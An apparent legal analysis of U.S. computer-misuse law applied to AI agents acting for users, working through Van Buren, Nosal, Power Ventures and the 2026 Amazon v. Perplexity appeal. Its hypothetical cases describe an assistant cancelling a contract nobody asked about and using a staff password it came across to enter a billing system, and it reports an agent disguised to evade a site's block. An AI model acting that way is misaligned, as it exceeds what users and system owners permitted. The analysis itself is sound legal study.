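# What counts as authorized access when AI agents act for users

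## The law of computer misuse and the four parties to an agent's action

Computer misuse laws punish people who enter a computer without permission, or who go further inside it than their permission allows. The main federal one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, traces it to 1984. The first version protected little beyond national security information, financial records and government computers. Congress substantially amended it in 1986 and has widened it repeatedly since. All fifty states also have their own computer misuse statutes.

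As Kerr explained in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), most computer misuse statutes start from unauthorized access and add further elements, such as an intent to defraud, to define separate crimes. Much therefore depends on the concepts of access and authorization, which legislators adopted when they could assume that a person was gaining access.

AI agents make that assumption unsafe. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, such as logging in, clicking or running code. Unlike an ordinary script, which follows steps that somebody wrote down, an agent starts from a goal and works out the steps as it goes, so its user may not know in advance which pages it will open. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from the NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity center, describes agents as working "with limited human supervision".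 *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sorts them into chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents for businesses. The examples below concern the consumer kinds because those most often act inside an account that belongs to somebody else.

### How an agent comes to hold a user's access

The simplest way is to let the agent use a browser session that is already open. When a customer logs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as the customer, so an agent working inside her browser can use the session without seeing her password. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for the company's Atlas browser, listed limits for this situation: the agent could not download files or reach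 other programs on the computer, and it paused on sites such as banks' to make sure the user was watching. Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and so was not logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI has since moved to discontinue Atlas. Its notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*, tells them to treat cookies and session files as sensitive data. A copied cookie can give someone access to an account without a password until the session ends.

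A user can also give the agent her password, either by typing it in or by letting the agent use a password manager. The agent's login then looks like an ordinary customer login unless the agent identifies itself or the site detects unusual behavior. The password lets the agent do everything the account allows, and the user can't limit it to what the task requires.

Delegated tokens deal with that problem. The user approves the agent on a page run by the website, and the website issues the agent its own credential. The credential can allow some actions and not others (reading bills, say, but not closing the account), it can expire, and the website can cancel it without changing the user's password. It is still unclear how well such methods suit agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft plan for working on that question, *Accelerating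 the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

An agent may also gain access that nobody gave it. A password left in a shared document or an old email works for any software that reads it.

### The four parties

Each of these arrangements involves the same four parties. The user is the person or business that gives the agent its task. The provider is the company that supplies and runs the agent. If a different company built the underlying model, that company is the developer. The system owner controls the website or computer that the agent reaches. The fourth party is the agent, which carries out the relevant acts but cannot be held legally responsible for them.

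The CFAA applies to "whoever" does what it forbids, and it defines a person as an individual, a firm, a government body or some other "legal or other entity". American agency law suggests that this definition excludes software, though a very loose reading of the last words might include it. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, by Wu, quotes the standard restatement of that law, under which "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", since a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties. The word "agent" can therefore mislead lawyers, because in agency law an agent is a person who acts for someone else and owes them loyalty. An AI agent is legally closer to a tool, so if anyone is liable for what it does, it must be the user, the provider or the developer.

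### What the CFAA requires

The statute contains seven offenses. Section 1030(a)(2) matters most for agents and is also the offense prosecutors charge most often. It covers people who get information from a "protected computer" by intentionally entering it without authorization or by going beyond the access they have.

Two of these elements are easy to meet. A protected computer is, among other things, one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and courts have taken this to include any computer connected to the internet. According to Berris, looking at information on a screen is enough to obtain it, even if no one steals or copies it. An agent therefore obtains information as soon as it opens an account page.

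The government must show that the defendant intended to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the authorization given. A 1986 Senate report explained that the intent requirement was there to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The government need not show that the defendant wanted the information, or meant to use it or to defraud anyone.

The remaining element, authorization, is poorly drafted. The statute never defines "without authorization", which courts have mostly read as describing outsiders, people with no permission to enter the computer at all. Section 1030(e)(6) defines "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer "with authorization" and then using that access to obtain or alter information that "the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". But this definition relies on the undefined word "authorization" and gives no test of who is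 entitled to what. Courts disagreed for decades over whether someone who is allowed to open a file violates the statute by opening it for a bad reason, until the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that they do not.

The distinction between the two phrases matters because some of the seven offenses, including trespass on government computers, cover only people who act without authorization. Section 1030(a)(2) also covers people who exceed authorized access.

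A first offense under § 1030(a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the access furthered another crime or a tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. It is ten years if the offender has an earlier conviction under the statute. The one-year maximum may rarely apply to a company that sells an agent, because the company would struggle to argue that it didn't run the product for commercial advantage. The maximum fine for an organization convicted of a felony is normally $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more.

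Most disputes over agents will probably be civil suits. Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The suit must also involve one of five kinds of harm. Four are unusual in commercial disputes: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. In practice, plaintiffs use the fifth, which is losses totaling at least $5,000 within a year. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a client note from the law firm Cooley, lists this loss as the last of five things a civil plaintiff must show, after intentional access, lack of authorization, information obtained and a protected computer.

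The definition of "loss" favors system owners. It covers the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring data, along with revenue lost and other costs incurred because service was interrupted. A company that pays engineers to investigate an intrusion can reach $5,000 quickly. A customer whose agent bought the wrong thing will usually lose much less, and it is doubtful that her kind of loss fits the definition at all. No one can sue under § 1030(g) over the negligent design of software, so a customer who thinks a company built its agent carelessly must sue under another law.

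Most published decisions on the CFAA come from civil suits, but courts interpret the statute's words the same way in criminal cases. A ruling in a dispute between two companies over a shopping assistant therefore also helps settle what counts as a federal crime.

### Two permissions, four cases

People use the word "authorized" in two senses when they talk about agents. It can mean that the system owner permits the agent to enter the computer, or that the user's instructions allow what the agent does for her once it is inside. These permissions protect different interests, and an agent can have either without the other.

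As the title of Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* suggests, a user may permit access that the platform forbids. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) considered a company that had logged in to Facebook with credentials that users had willingly shared. The court held that once Facebook had told the company to stop, the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The reverse can also happen, when the system's owner has no objection but the user never asked for what the agent did. This situation has had less attention, perhaps because it rarely harms companies with lawyers.

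How easily the user's permission can be confused with the website's depends on how the agent gets access. With a delegated token, the user approves the access and the website issues the credential, so one procedure yields both permissions and leaves a record of each. With a shared password or an open session, the procedure involves only the user. The website's position on agents, if it has stated one, is in a separate document such as its terms of use or a letter.

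For example, a user asks an AI assistant to move her electricity account to the cheapest tariff her supplier offers. The supplier is the system owner because it runs the website and the billing system behind it.

| | What the assistant does | Does the supplier permit it? | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Switches the tariff in her account | Yes | Yes |
| Case 2 | Switches the tariff in her account, although the supplier forbids AI agents | No | Yes |
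| Case 3 | Switches the tariff and also cancels her gas contract, which her account allows | Yes | No |
| Case 4 | Uses a staff password it came across to reach the billing system | No | No |

Case 1 is the ordinary use of an agent, and nobody objects to it. In Case 2, the "No" in the supplier's column records the supplier's wishes, which the law may or may not give effect to. The user is a customer with a valid login, and the supplier would have let her make the same change by hand, so its objection is to her choice of software. It is contested whether such an objection takes away her permission to enter or only puts a condition on how she behaves once inside. The answer may depend on whether the supplier wrote its ban into its terms, sent it in a letter or built it into the site.

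In Case 3 the supplier's computer did what it was built to do for a customer with that login, so the person wronged is the user. Yet the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access includes altering information that "the accesser" is not entitled to alter. The assistant did alter information, so whether it violated the statute depends on who the accesser is. If it is the user, there is no violation, because she was entitled to cancel her own gas contract. If it is the provider, the obvious source of its entitlement is her instruction, which did not mention gas.

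The access in Case 4 was clearly unauthorized, since a customer's assistant has no business in the billing system and a staff password is a clear barrier. The supplier would also have little trouble showing $5,000 in losses, because a company that finds a stranger in its billing system has to work out what the stranger touched. Intention is harder to establish. The statute requires somebody to have accessed the computer intentionally, and it is far from obvious who that was. The user wanted a cheaper tariff and knew nothing about the password, and the provider may have known nothing about this user or what its software had found. The plainest intrusion of the four may therefore be hard to attribute to anyone, whereas in Case 2, where the harm is slight, several people knew exactly what the agent was doing.

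A court that hears a claim in any of these cases must settle up to five questions: who accessed the supplier's computer, what made that access unauthorized, how far the user's permission reached, what the person who accessed the computer had to know or intend, and who pays for the loss. An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary, as it did in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon's request to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant off its site.

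## What makes access unauthorized

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity, the AI company that makes the assistant, had permission to be on Amazon's site, because the judges thought it had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Another court will eventually have to decide that question under a statute that does not define "authorization". Judges have developed several tests, but in cases about employees leaving for a competitor, a police sergeant who sold a database search, and companies that copied data from social networks. The tests produce the most conflicting results when a system owner accepts the user but objects to her software.

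### Disloyal employees and broken rules

The broadest test comes from *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Jacob Citrin worked for a real estate business that lent him a laptop. According to the company, he decided to quit and start his own business, in breach of his contract, and wiped the laptop before returning it. CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers, reported that he had loaded a secure-erasure program so nobody could recover the files. Citrin replied that his contract allowed him to "return or destroy" data when his employment ended.

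The court ruled against Citrin. In a passage that the Wisconsin Law Journal (2006) quoted, it held that his authorization ended when he decided to destroy the files, because agency law requires an employee to be loyal. It called the difference between acting without authorization and exceeding it "paper thin, but not quite invisible", and it treated Citrin as acting without authorization, like an outsider. On this view, a change in someone's intentions can end their authorization even if nobody has told them so and their password still works.

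The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning three years later in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*. The court held that an employer authorizes an employee to use a computer by giving him permission to use it. As the law firm Mintz explained, the employee's disloyalty does not cancel that permission.

The same court then had to decide whether breaking an employer's rules could make access unauthorized, though disloyalty did not. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They used their own credentials to download names and contact details from a confidential database, then passed them to him. Korn/Ferry allowed them to use the database but had a policy against disclosing its contents. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access.

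The court threw those charges out by nine votes to two. In *United States v. Nosal*, Kozinski (2012) read the statute as covering people who open files that are closed to them. Under this reading, people who misuse files they are allowed to open may be breaking other laws, but they are not hacking. The government's reading would have turned a law against hacking into a general law against misappropriating information. The court also wanted to stop private companies from shaping criminal law through their computer policies, as WilmerHale (2012) noted in a summary for clients. Lawyers call this decision *Nosal I* because Nosal's case later returned to the court.

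### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court took up the same problem in *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo reported the request, and the FBI had him offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met at a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although his department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

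The Supreme Court reversed in *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021), largely because of the word "so" in the CFAA's definition, which covers information that the accesser "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances". An employee could then lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help with a job application. The Court held that "so" refers to the only method the definition had mentioned, which is using a computer one is authorized to access. If an employee's access extends to a folder, her reason for opening it doesn't matter. If it does not, she violates the statute by getting into the folder, even if she could have asked for the same document on paper.

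The Court drew the gates-up-or-down test from this. Under the test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. The test applies to both of the statute's phrases, "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access". It seems hard to reconcile with *Citrin*, since Citrin's decision did not block his access to the laptop.

The Court also said that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", including reading the news at work and using a pseudonym on Facebook. Liability would also depend on how a policy was worded. One police department might forbid officers to use a database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes. What Van Buren did would be a crime in the first department but not in the second,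 even though the departments may have seen no difference between the two rules.

What counts as a gate is less clear. In footnote 8, the Court declined to say whether only technological ("code-based") limits count or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. The Court held that breaking a rule about purposes, like the one in Van Buren's department, is not enough to make access unauthorized. But footnote 8 leaves open the status of a rule about entry that no code enforces, such as an employer telling staff never to open an unlocked folder. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that "policy gates" remain possible in principle. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that the footnote is less of a concern because the rest of the opinion points toward a narrow reading of the gate metaphor.

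Some computers are open to anyone, so using them requires no permission. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), LinkedIn had sent a letter telling hiQ Labs, whose business depended on copying public LinkedIn profiles with automated software, to stop, and had used technical measures to block it. The Ninth Circuit distinguished computers open to the general public from those that require permission, which a visitor may or may not have. It concluded that public profiles probably belonged in the open category, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw. The court feared that a different rule would give companies like LinkedIn "free rein to decide, on any basis, who can collect and use data". The ruling carries less weight than *Van Buren* because it was preliminary, and hiQ only had to raise a serious question. Still, it suggests that an AI agent reading a public price list is unlikely to violate the CFAA,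 even if the site's owner objects to agents.

### When the user agrees and the owner objects

Private accounts are harder because both the account holder and the system owner have a claim to decide who may enter. Nosal's second appeal, *Nosal II* (2016), concerned access to Korn/Ferry's database after he and two colleagues had left the firm and it had revoked their credentials. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. David Nosal*, they kept using the database with a login that a current employee had shared with them. The court upheld Nosal's conviction by two votes to one. Once Korn/Ferry had revoked the group's access, an employee could not restore it by lending her login.

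The majority said that Nosal's case bore little resemblance to asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass. A post on the magazine Reason's website found this explanation weak, and so did the dissenting judge, Stephen Reinhardt. Courthouse News reported that he saw no "workable line" between Nosal's password sharing and that of millions of ordinary people whose providers may also forbid it. In a passage that JD Supra reprinted, he argued that we would not convict a man of breaking and entering if a houseguest had invited him in and the homeowner objected. The comparison fits AI agents better than it fit Nosal, because a customer has an account for her own use, while the Korn/Ferry employee had her login for the firm's use.

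*Power Ventures*, decided the same year, involved a company whose position was closer to that of an agent's provider. Power ran a website that gathered a person's data from several social networks. In December 2008 it offered users a button marked "Yes, I do!", which let Power send invitations to their friends through Facebook. Power did not use Facebook Connect, Facebook's approved channel for outside services. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. According to Midpage, Power got around the block and admitted that it had kept copying data.

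In the court's view, Power had at least arguable permission until the letter arrived, because its users had done something like letting a friend log in to their email. After that, the users' consent was not enough. The judges compared Power to a man who wants to fetch a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The friend's consent doesn't help him if the bank won't let him in. The bank has a good reason to keep out an armed man, but the court did not require Facebook to have a good reason for keeping out Power. In a footnote, the court added that getting around an IP block would not by itself make access unauthorized, since a blocked visitor may not realize that anyone has withdrawn permission.

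*Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) is the best precedent for a provider. Rimini sold technical support to companies with licenses for Oracle's software and used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for them. Oracle's terms of use prohibited the tools. As Wu recounts, the Ninth Circuit held that someone who may take data does not violate California's computer misuse act by taking it with a forbidden method. An agent that does for a customer what she could have done by hand is in much the same position. But because the case was decided under state law, it does not bind courts interpreting the CFAA.

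The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* by reasoning that Rimini was entitled to take what it took. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Power's users were presumably entitled to see their own Facebook data too. A better explanation may be that Facebook had told Power to stay out altogether, while Oracle's terms restricted how people downloaded. But a website's owner can express the same objection to agents in either form, by writing "AI agents may not enter" or "customers may not use AI agents". This is the same problem raised by the two police departments' nearly identical rules.

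### Code, contract and social norms

Law professor Orin Kerr, whose *Cybercrime's Scope* first set out many of these problems, has tried to find a principle behind the cases. Barrett cited his work five times in *Van Buren*, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

A system owner can limit access by code, as when a site demands a password. It can do so by contract, through terms of use or a workplace policy. Where neither settles the matter, social norms may, meaning the shared understandings that tell people they can walk into a shop during opening hours but not into a stranger's kitchen. (A court relied on something like norms in *United States v. Morris*, an early case about a program that spread across the internet by using other software in ways its makers had not intended.)

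In *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr argued that only people who get around limits in code should face liability for unauthorized access. If breaking a contract were enough, whoever wrote the terms of use would decide what is a crime. Norms are fairer, but people have had little time to develop them for computers, and courts may have to choose which ones to enforce. Kerr would choose authentication, a check on who the visitor is. Websites are open by default, since a server sends its pages to almost any browser that requests them, so people need a clear sign that an area is closed, and a password prompt gives everyone the same one. The Ninth Circuit quoted this argument with approval in *hiQ*.

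Authentication raises a further problem when someone uses another person's password. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) repeats a test he first proposed in 2016: the user is authorized if, and only if, he is acting as the password holder's agent. Kerr compares this to a business owner giving an employee a house key to feed the pets. The employee was trespassing when he later used the key for his own purposes. In the full post for Reason, Kerr adds that he gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and for that purpose "she was me". By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password to LendingTree's website and used it to enrich himself. Kerr thinks Rich was in the same position as someone who had guessed the password.

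This test makes authorization depend partly on purpose, which is in tension with *Van Buren*, but the two can probably coexist. Van Buren had his own login, and his motive did not make his access unauthorized. A borrower's only permission comes through the account holder, and it is hard to tell whether he is using her permission or just her password without asking what he is using the account for. However, a court that applied *Van Buren*'s "gates-up-or-down" test literally might find the access authorized simply because the password worked.

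### The electricity customer again

We can now apply the tests to the customer who asks an assistant to move her to her supplier's cheapest tariff. Suppose for now that the assistant's provider is the one who accesses the supplier's computer. Under every test, access is authorized in Case 1, where nobody objects, and unauthorized in Case 4, where the assistant uses a staff password it came across. *Nosal II* leaves little doubt about Case 4, since Nosal lost even though an employee had given him her password.

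The other two cases divide the tests.

| Test | Case 2: the assistant switches the tariff although the supplier forbids AI agents | Case 3: the assistant also cancels the gas contract, which nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (*Citrin*) | Authorized; the provider owes the supplier no loyalty | Doubtful; any disloyalty is to the user, who does not own the computer |
| Gates made only of code (*Van Buren*, on one reading of footnote 8) | Authorized, unless a block on AI software is a gate | Authorized; the login opens the page |
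| Gates made of code or policy (*Van Buren*, on the other reading) | Perhaps unauthorized, if the ban is a rule about entry | Authorized; the supplier lets customers cancel |
| Revocation (*Power Ventures*) | Unauthorized once the supplier has told the provider to stop | Authorized; the supplier has revoked nothing |
| Forbidden method (*Rimini*) | Authorized | Unclear; the user never permitted the cancellation |
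| Acting for the account holder (Kerr) | Authorized; the assistant is doing what she asked | Unauthorized, if the cancellation falls outside her instruction |

*Citrin* fits badly because Citrin's employer both owned the laptop and was owed his loyalty. With a consumer's agent, the supplier owns the computer, but the user is the one who can claim disloyalty. It also isn't obvious what would correspond to Citrin's decision to wipe the files when the provider made no decision about this customer.

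Case 2 depends almost entirely on how the supplier objected. If the ban is only in its terms of use, *Nosal I* and *Van Buren* favor the provider, though footnote 8 of *Van Buren* leaves some doubt. A letter to the provider changes this in the Ninth Circuit, where *Power Ventures* is still good law. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity, argues that if a letter can make access criminal, a platform can use one to stop journalists and researchers whose findings it dislikes. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or canceled. Over half of those interviewed mentioned a fear of being sued. The brief also asserts that the Ninth Circuit has never allowed liability merely because someone knew about a written policy. That is true, but Facebook's letter in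 *Power Ventures* ordered one company to stop, and the court treated it as much more than a policy.

Kerr's test reverses the usual result. The supplier's objection to agents matters less in Case 2, and the provider faces the most legal risk in Case 3, where the supplier has no complaint. This is attractive if one thinks the user is the one who needs protecting. Oddly, though, the CFAA would then treat a provider's mistake about a customer's wishes like a break-in at the electricity company. The intent requirement may prevent that in practice.

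Some of what the assistant did needed no authorization. Suppliers usually publish their tariffs, and under *hiQ* anybody's software may read them. The EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights group that also supported Perplexity, says the same of Amazon's product pages, which are open to any browser, logged in or not. Amazon accepts that the CFAA does not cover public websites, according to the ACLU, but it objected to agents reading those pages while logged in to a customer's account. Kerr's post raises a related doubt about whether a shopping account is a gate at all. The accounts in *Power Ventures* protected private messages, while many shops ask for a login mainly to keep track of customers, calculate shipping or target advertisements. There is a stronger case that an electricity account is private, since it holds a household's bills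 and lets anyone logged in change its contracts. Amazon's order histories and stored payment details are probably private too, even if its product pages are not.

### Is a block on AI software a gate?

The supplier's remaining option in Case 2 is to build its ban into the site. A site owner can identify visiting software partly by its user-agent string, a line of text that gives a browser's name and version. The text is unverified, and browsers have used it to imitate one another since the 1990s. The owner can also look for traffic patterns that identify a particular program.

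Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a string that would show when a customer had switched the assistant on, but Perplexity chose not to. The Ninth Circuit described that choice as the core of the dispute. Amazon's engineers then worked out a digital fingerprint for the assistant from network traffic and browser data, as Wu reports, and blocked it for a time. The trial judge found that Perplexity had deliberately evaded the block. Because the appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, no appeals court has yet said whether a block of this kind is a gate.

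Wu thinks it is not. The customers' credentials remained valid, and Amazon would have shown them the same pages in a different browser. Only the choice of tool was at issue, which makes the block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". Footnote 9 of *Van Buren* supports this argument, since it makes liability depend on "whether a user's credentials allow him to proceed past a computer's access gate". The Court's dislike of rules that depend on how private parties draft their terms also supports it. If a ban in the terms of use cannot create a crime, it would be strange if the owner could create one by enforcing the same ban through code.

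The opposing argument begins with the fact that code, unlike a contract, stops people. If a site blocks someone's software and he alters it until the site lets it through, he has got past a barrier in the ordinary sense, and can hardly say he didn't know about it. *Nosal I* offers some support for this argument. Kozinski imagined a database that employees could view on a screen but not copy. He suggested that an employee who defeated the security measures and copied it would be obtaining information in a way he was not entitled to. A customer who may see her account, but not through an agent, seems to be in a similar position. The example has lost some of its force since *Van Buren* gave the statute's word "so" a narrower meaning, and Kozinski offered it only on the assumption that "so" had to mean something. Footnote 8 of *Van Buren* doesn't settle the question for either side, because it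 leaves open whether contracts can be gates in addition to code and doesn't establish that every piece of code is one.

Owners also have good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is a person or a program. Much automated traffic is hostile, and a program that logs in to customers' accounts while posing as a human looks much like a thief with a list of stolen passwords. If the supplier cannot distinguish agents from people, it cannot ask for extra confirmation before an agent cancels a contract. In Case 3, it could not tell the user whether she or her software had cancelled the gas.

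Amazon also has a commercial reason, besides security, to block shopping agents. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) points out that Amazon makes money from advertisements, product placement and upselling, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses all three. Amazon itself runs a feature called "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. EFF warns that a veto over tools would let incumbents suppress competition. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), accepts that operators need the power to fend off attacks and that they will claim more of it than they need.

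These mixed motives make disguise difficult to judge. A provider that identifies its agent risks having it blocked, perhaps by a competitor, so it has a reason to hide the agent even if it means no harm. The owner then loses information it needs for honest purposes. Providers would have less reason to hide their agents if identified agents were not so easily excluded, but a court cannot arrange that under the CFAA because it can only decide whether the access was authorized.

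Wu's reading seems the better one for a block that sorts visitors by their software and ignores their credentials. Such a block doesn't check who anyone is, so it is not authentication in Kerr's sense. Treating it as a gate would also make authorization for people who use unusual browsers or accessibility tools depend on how each site is configured. Disguise may still be evidence that a provider knew the owner objected, and it may matter under contract or fraud law. A provider that works around a block after receiving a letter is also close to the facts of *Power Ventures*, if a court finds that the provider was the one accessing the site. *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, an essay that Truth on the Market published on the day of the Perplexity argument, concluded that Amazon probably should win under existing law, though it argued that property and contract law would handle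 such disputes better.

A supplier can use credentials to create a clear barrier to access. It can suspend the account of a customer who uses an agent, or require agents to log in with their own delegated tokens and refuse them any other way in. Amazon's terms already permit it to close such accounts, though doing so would shut out its own customers when they want to buy something. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating its users through those terms, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using Perplexity's assistant.

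## Who accesses a computer when an agent does the clicking

A court must know who accessed a computer before it can decide whether that person or company was authorized. In most CFAA cases this is obvious, because the defendant was the person at the keyboard. With an agent, it could be the customer who wanted the task done or the provider whose software worked out how to do it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to choose between them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

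### From a warning letter to an injunction

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can look for a product on Amazon and buy it. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this once the Assistant began shopping there.

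Amazon then sent Perplexity a formal demand letter on October 31, 2025. Amazon (2025) complained that the Assistant served customers badly, for instance by not letting them add a product to a delivery they had already arranged. Perplexity's terms also let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and according to the letter, Perplexity was deliberately hiding the agent from Amazon. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying it.

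Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. Amazon relied on the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would keep the Assistant out of the store until the court decided the case.

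Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco indicated at a hearing in March 2026 that she found it a close call, and she granted the injunction on March 9. In a short order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was using Comet to enter password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. *Power Ventures* seemed to settle the matter on those facts, since Facebook's users had also consented and Facebook had also refused access. She counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet toward the $5,000 loss that the statute requires.

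The injunction never took effect. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to seek help from the Ninth Circuit, where Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay suspended her order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. The court then expedited the appeal.

### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

The appeal depended on a fairly dull technical question, which is what connects to what. Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the opinion that decided it, took the clearest account from the brief that EFF and others had filed in support of Perplexity. A purchase goes roughly like this:

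1. The customer opens an Amazon page. Comet, running on her computer, requests the page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. She tells the Assistant what she wants, and the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser.
3. Her computer sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers, with her instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers send back directions for navigating the site.
5. The Assistant follows the directions in her browser, which sends Amazon the next request. Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats.

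Amazon's server exchanges data only with the customer's computer. Perplexity receives pictures of Amazon's pages, and its servers supply the directions, but on this account no Perplexity machine connects to an Amazon machine.

Perplexity argued that it had therefore never entered Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. It also said that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what its user directed. MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026) summarized a later brief, in which Perplexity added that building a browser and responding automatically to customers' prompts did not amount to intentionally accessing Amazon's servers.

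Amazon replied that Safari displays a page and waits, whereas the Assistant moves around the store by itself, under directions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that if the agent acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers guide it, its actions are Perplexity's. Power had also carried out a simple task for its users, but the Ninth Circuit still held it liable.

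At the argument in Seattle on June 11, the judges asked who had accessed the site and whether Perplexity had the necessary intent. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the case as "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He thought much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one of the judges also worried about unintended consequences from upholding the injunction under a law that long predates AI agents.

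### Why the panel chose the user

The three judges vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026, without a dissent. Smith first ruled out the Assistant itself as the one accessing the computer. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He took the definition of "whoever" from a section that Congress wrote for the federal firearms laws. The CFAA has its own, looser definition, but the difference matters little here because Amazon was suing Perplexity, and a corporation is a "whoever" under any definition. That still left the question of who was using the Assistant.

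The panel accepted that Perplexity might access Amazon through the Assistant, even though no Perplexity machine contacted Amazon directly. It took the meaning of access from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court had described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, and asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had entered them, and that the Assistant helped her once she was there. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities did not "by themselves" mean that it had gained entry.

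The opinion gives little further reason for this step, and it needed one. The conclusion correctly describes the network traffic, but a person can also use a machine by telling it what to do. Suppose a thief installs software on a woman's laptop and, from another country, steers her browser into her bank account. Only her computer contacts the bank, but nobody would say that she, and not the thief, had accessed the bank's computer. The obvious difference is that Perplexity's customers asked for its help. That is a good reason to treat Perplexity differently from the thief, but it doesn't depend on which computer sent the request.

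Precedent was of limited help to either side. The court in *Power Ventures* had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and focused on whether Facebook had permitted it. The panel conceded that the earlier opinion implied that Power was the one gaining access, but an uncontested assumption does not bind a later court as a ruling does. Perplexity's preferred case was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers when it copied, from a user's machine, the data Facebook sent as the user browsed. The panel thought that case imperfect too, because the Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively.

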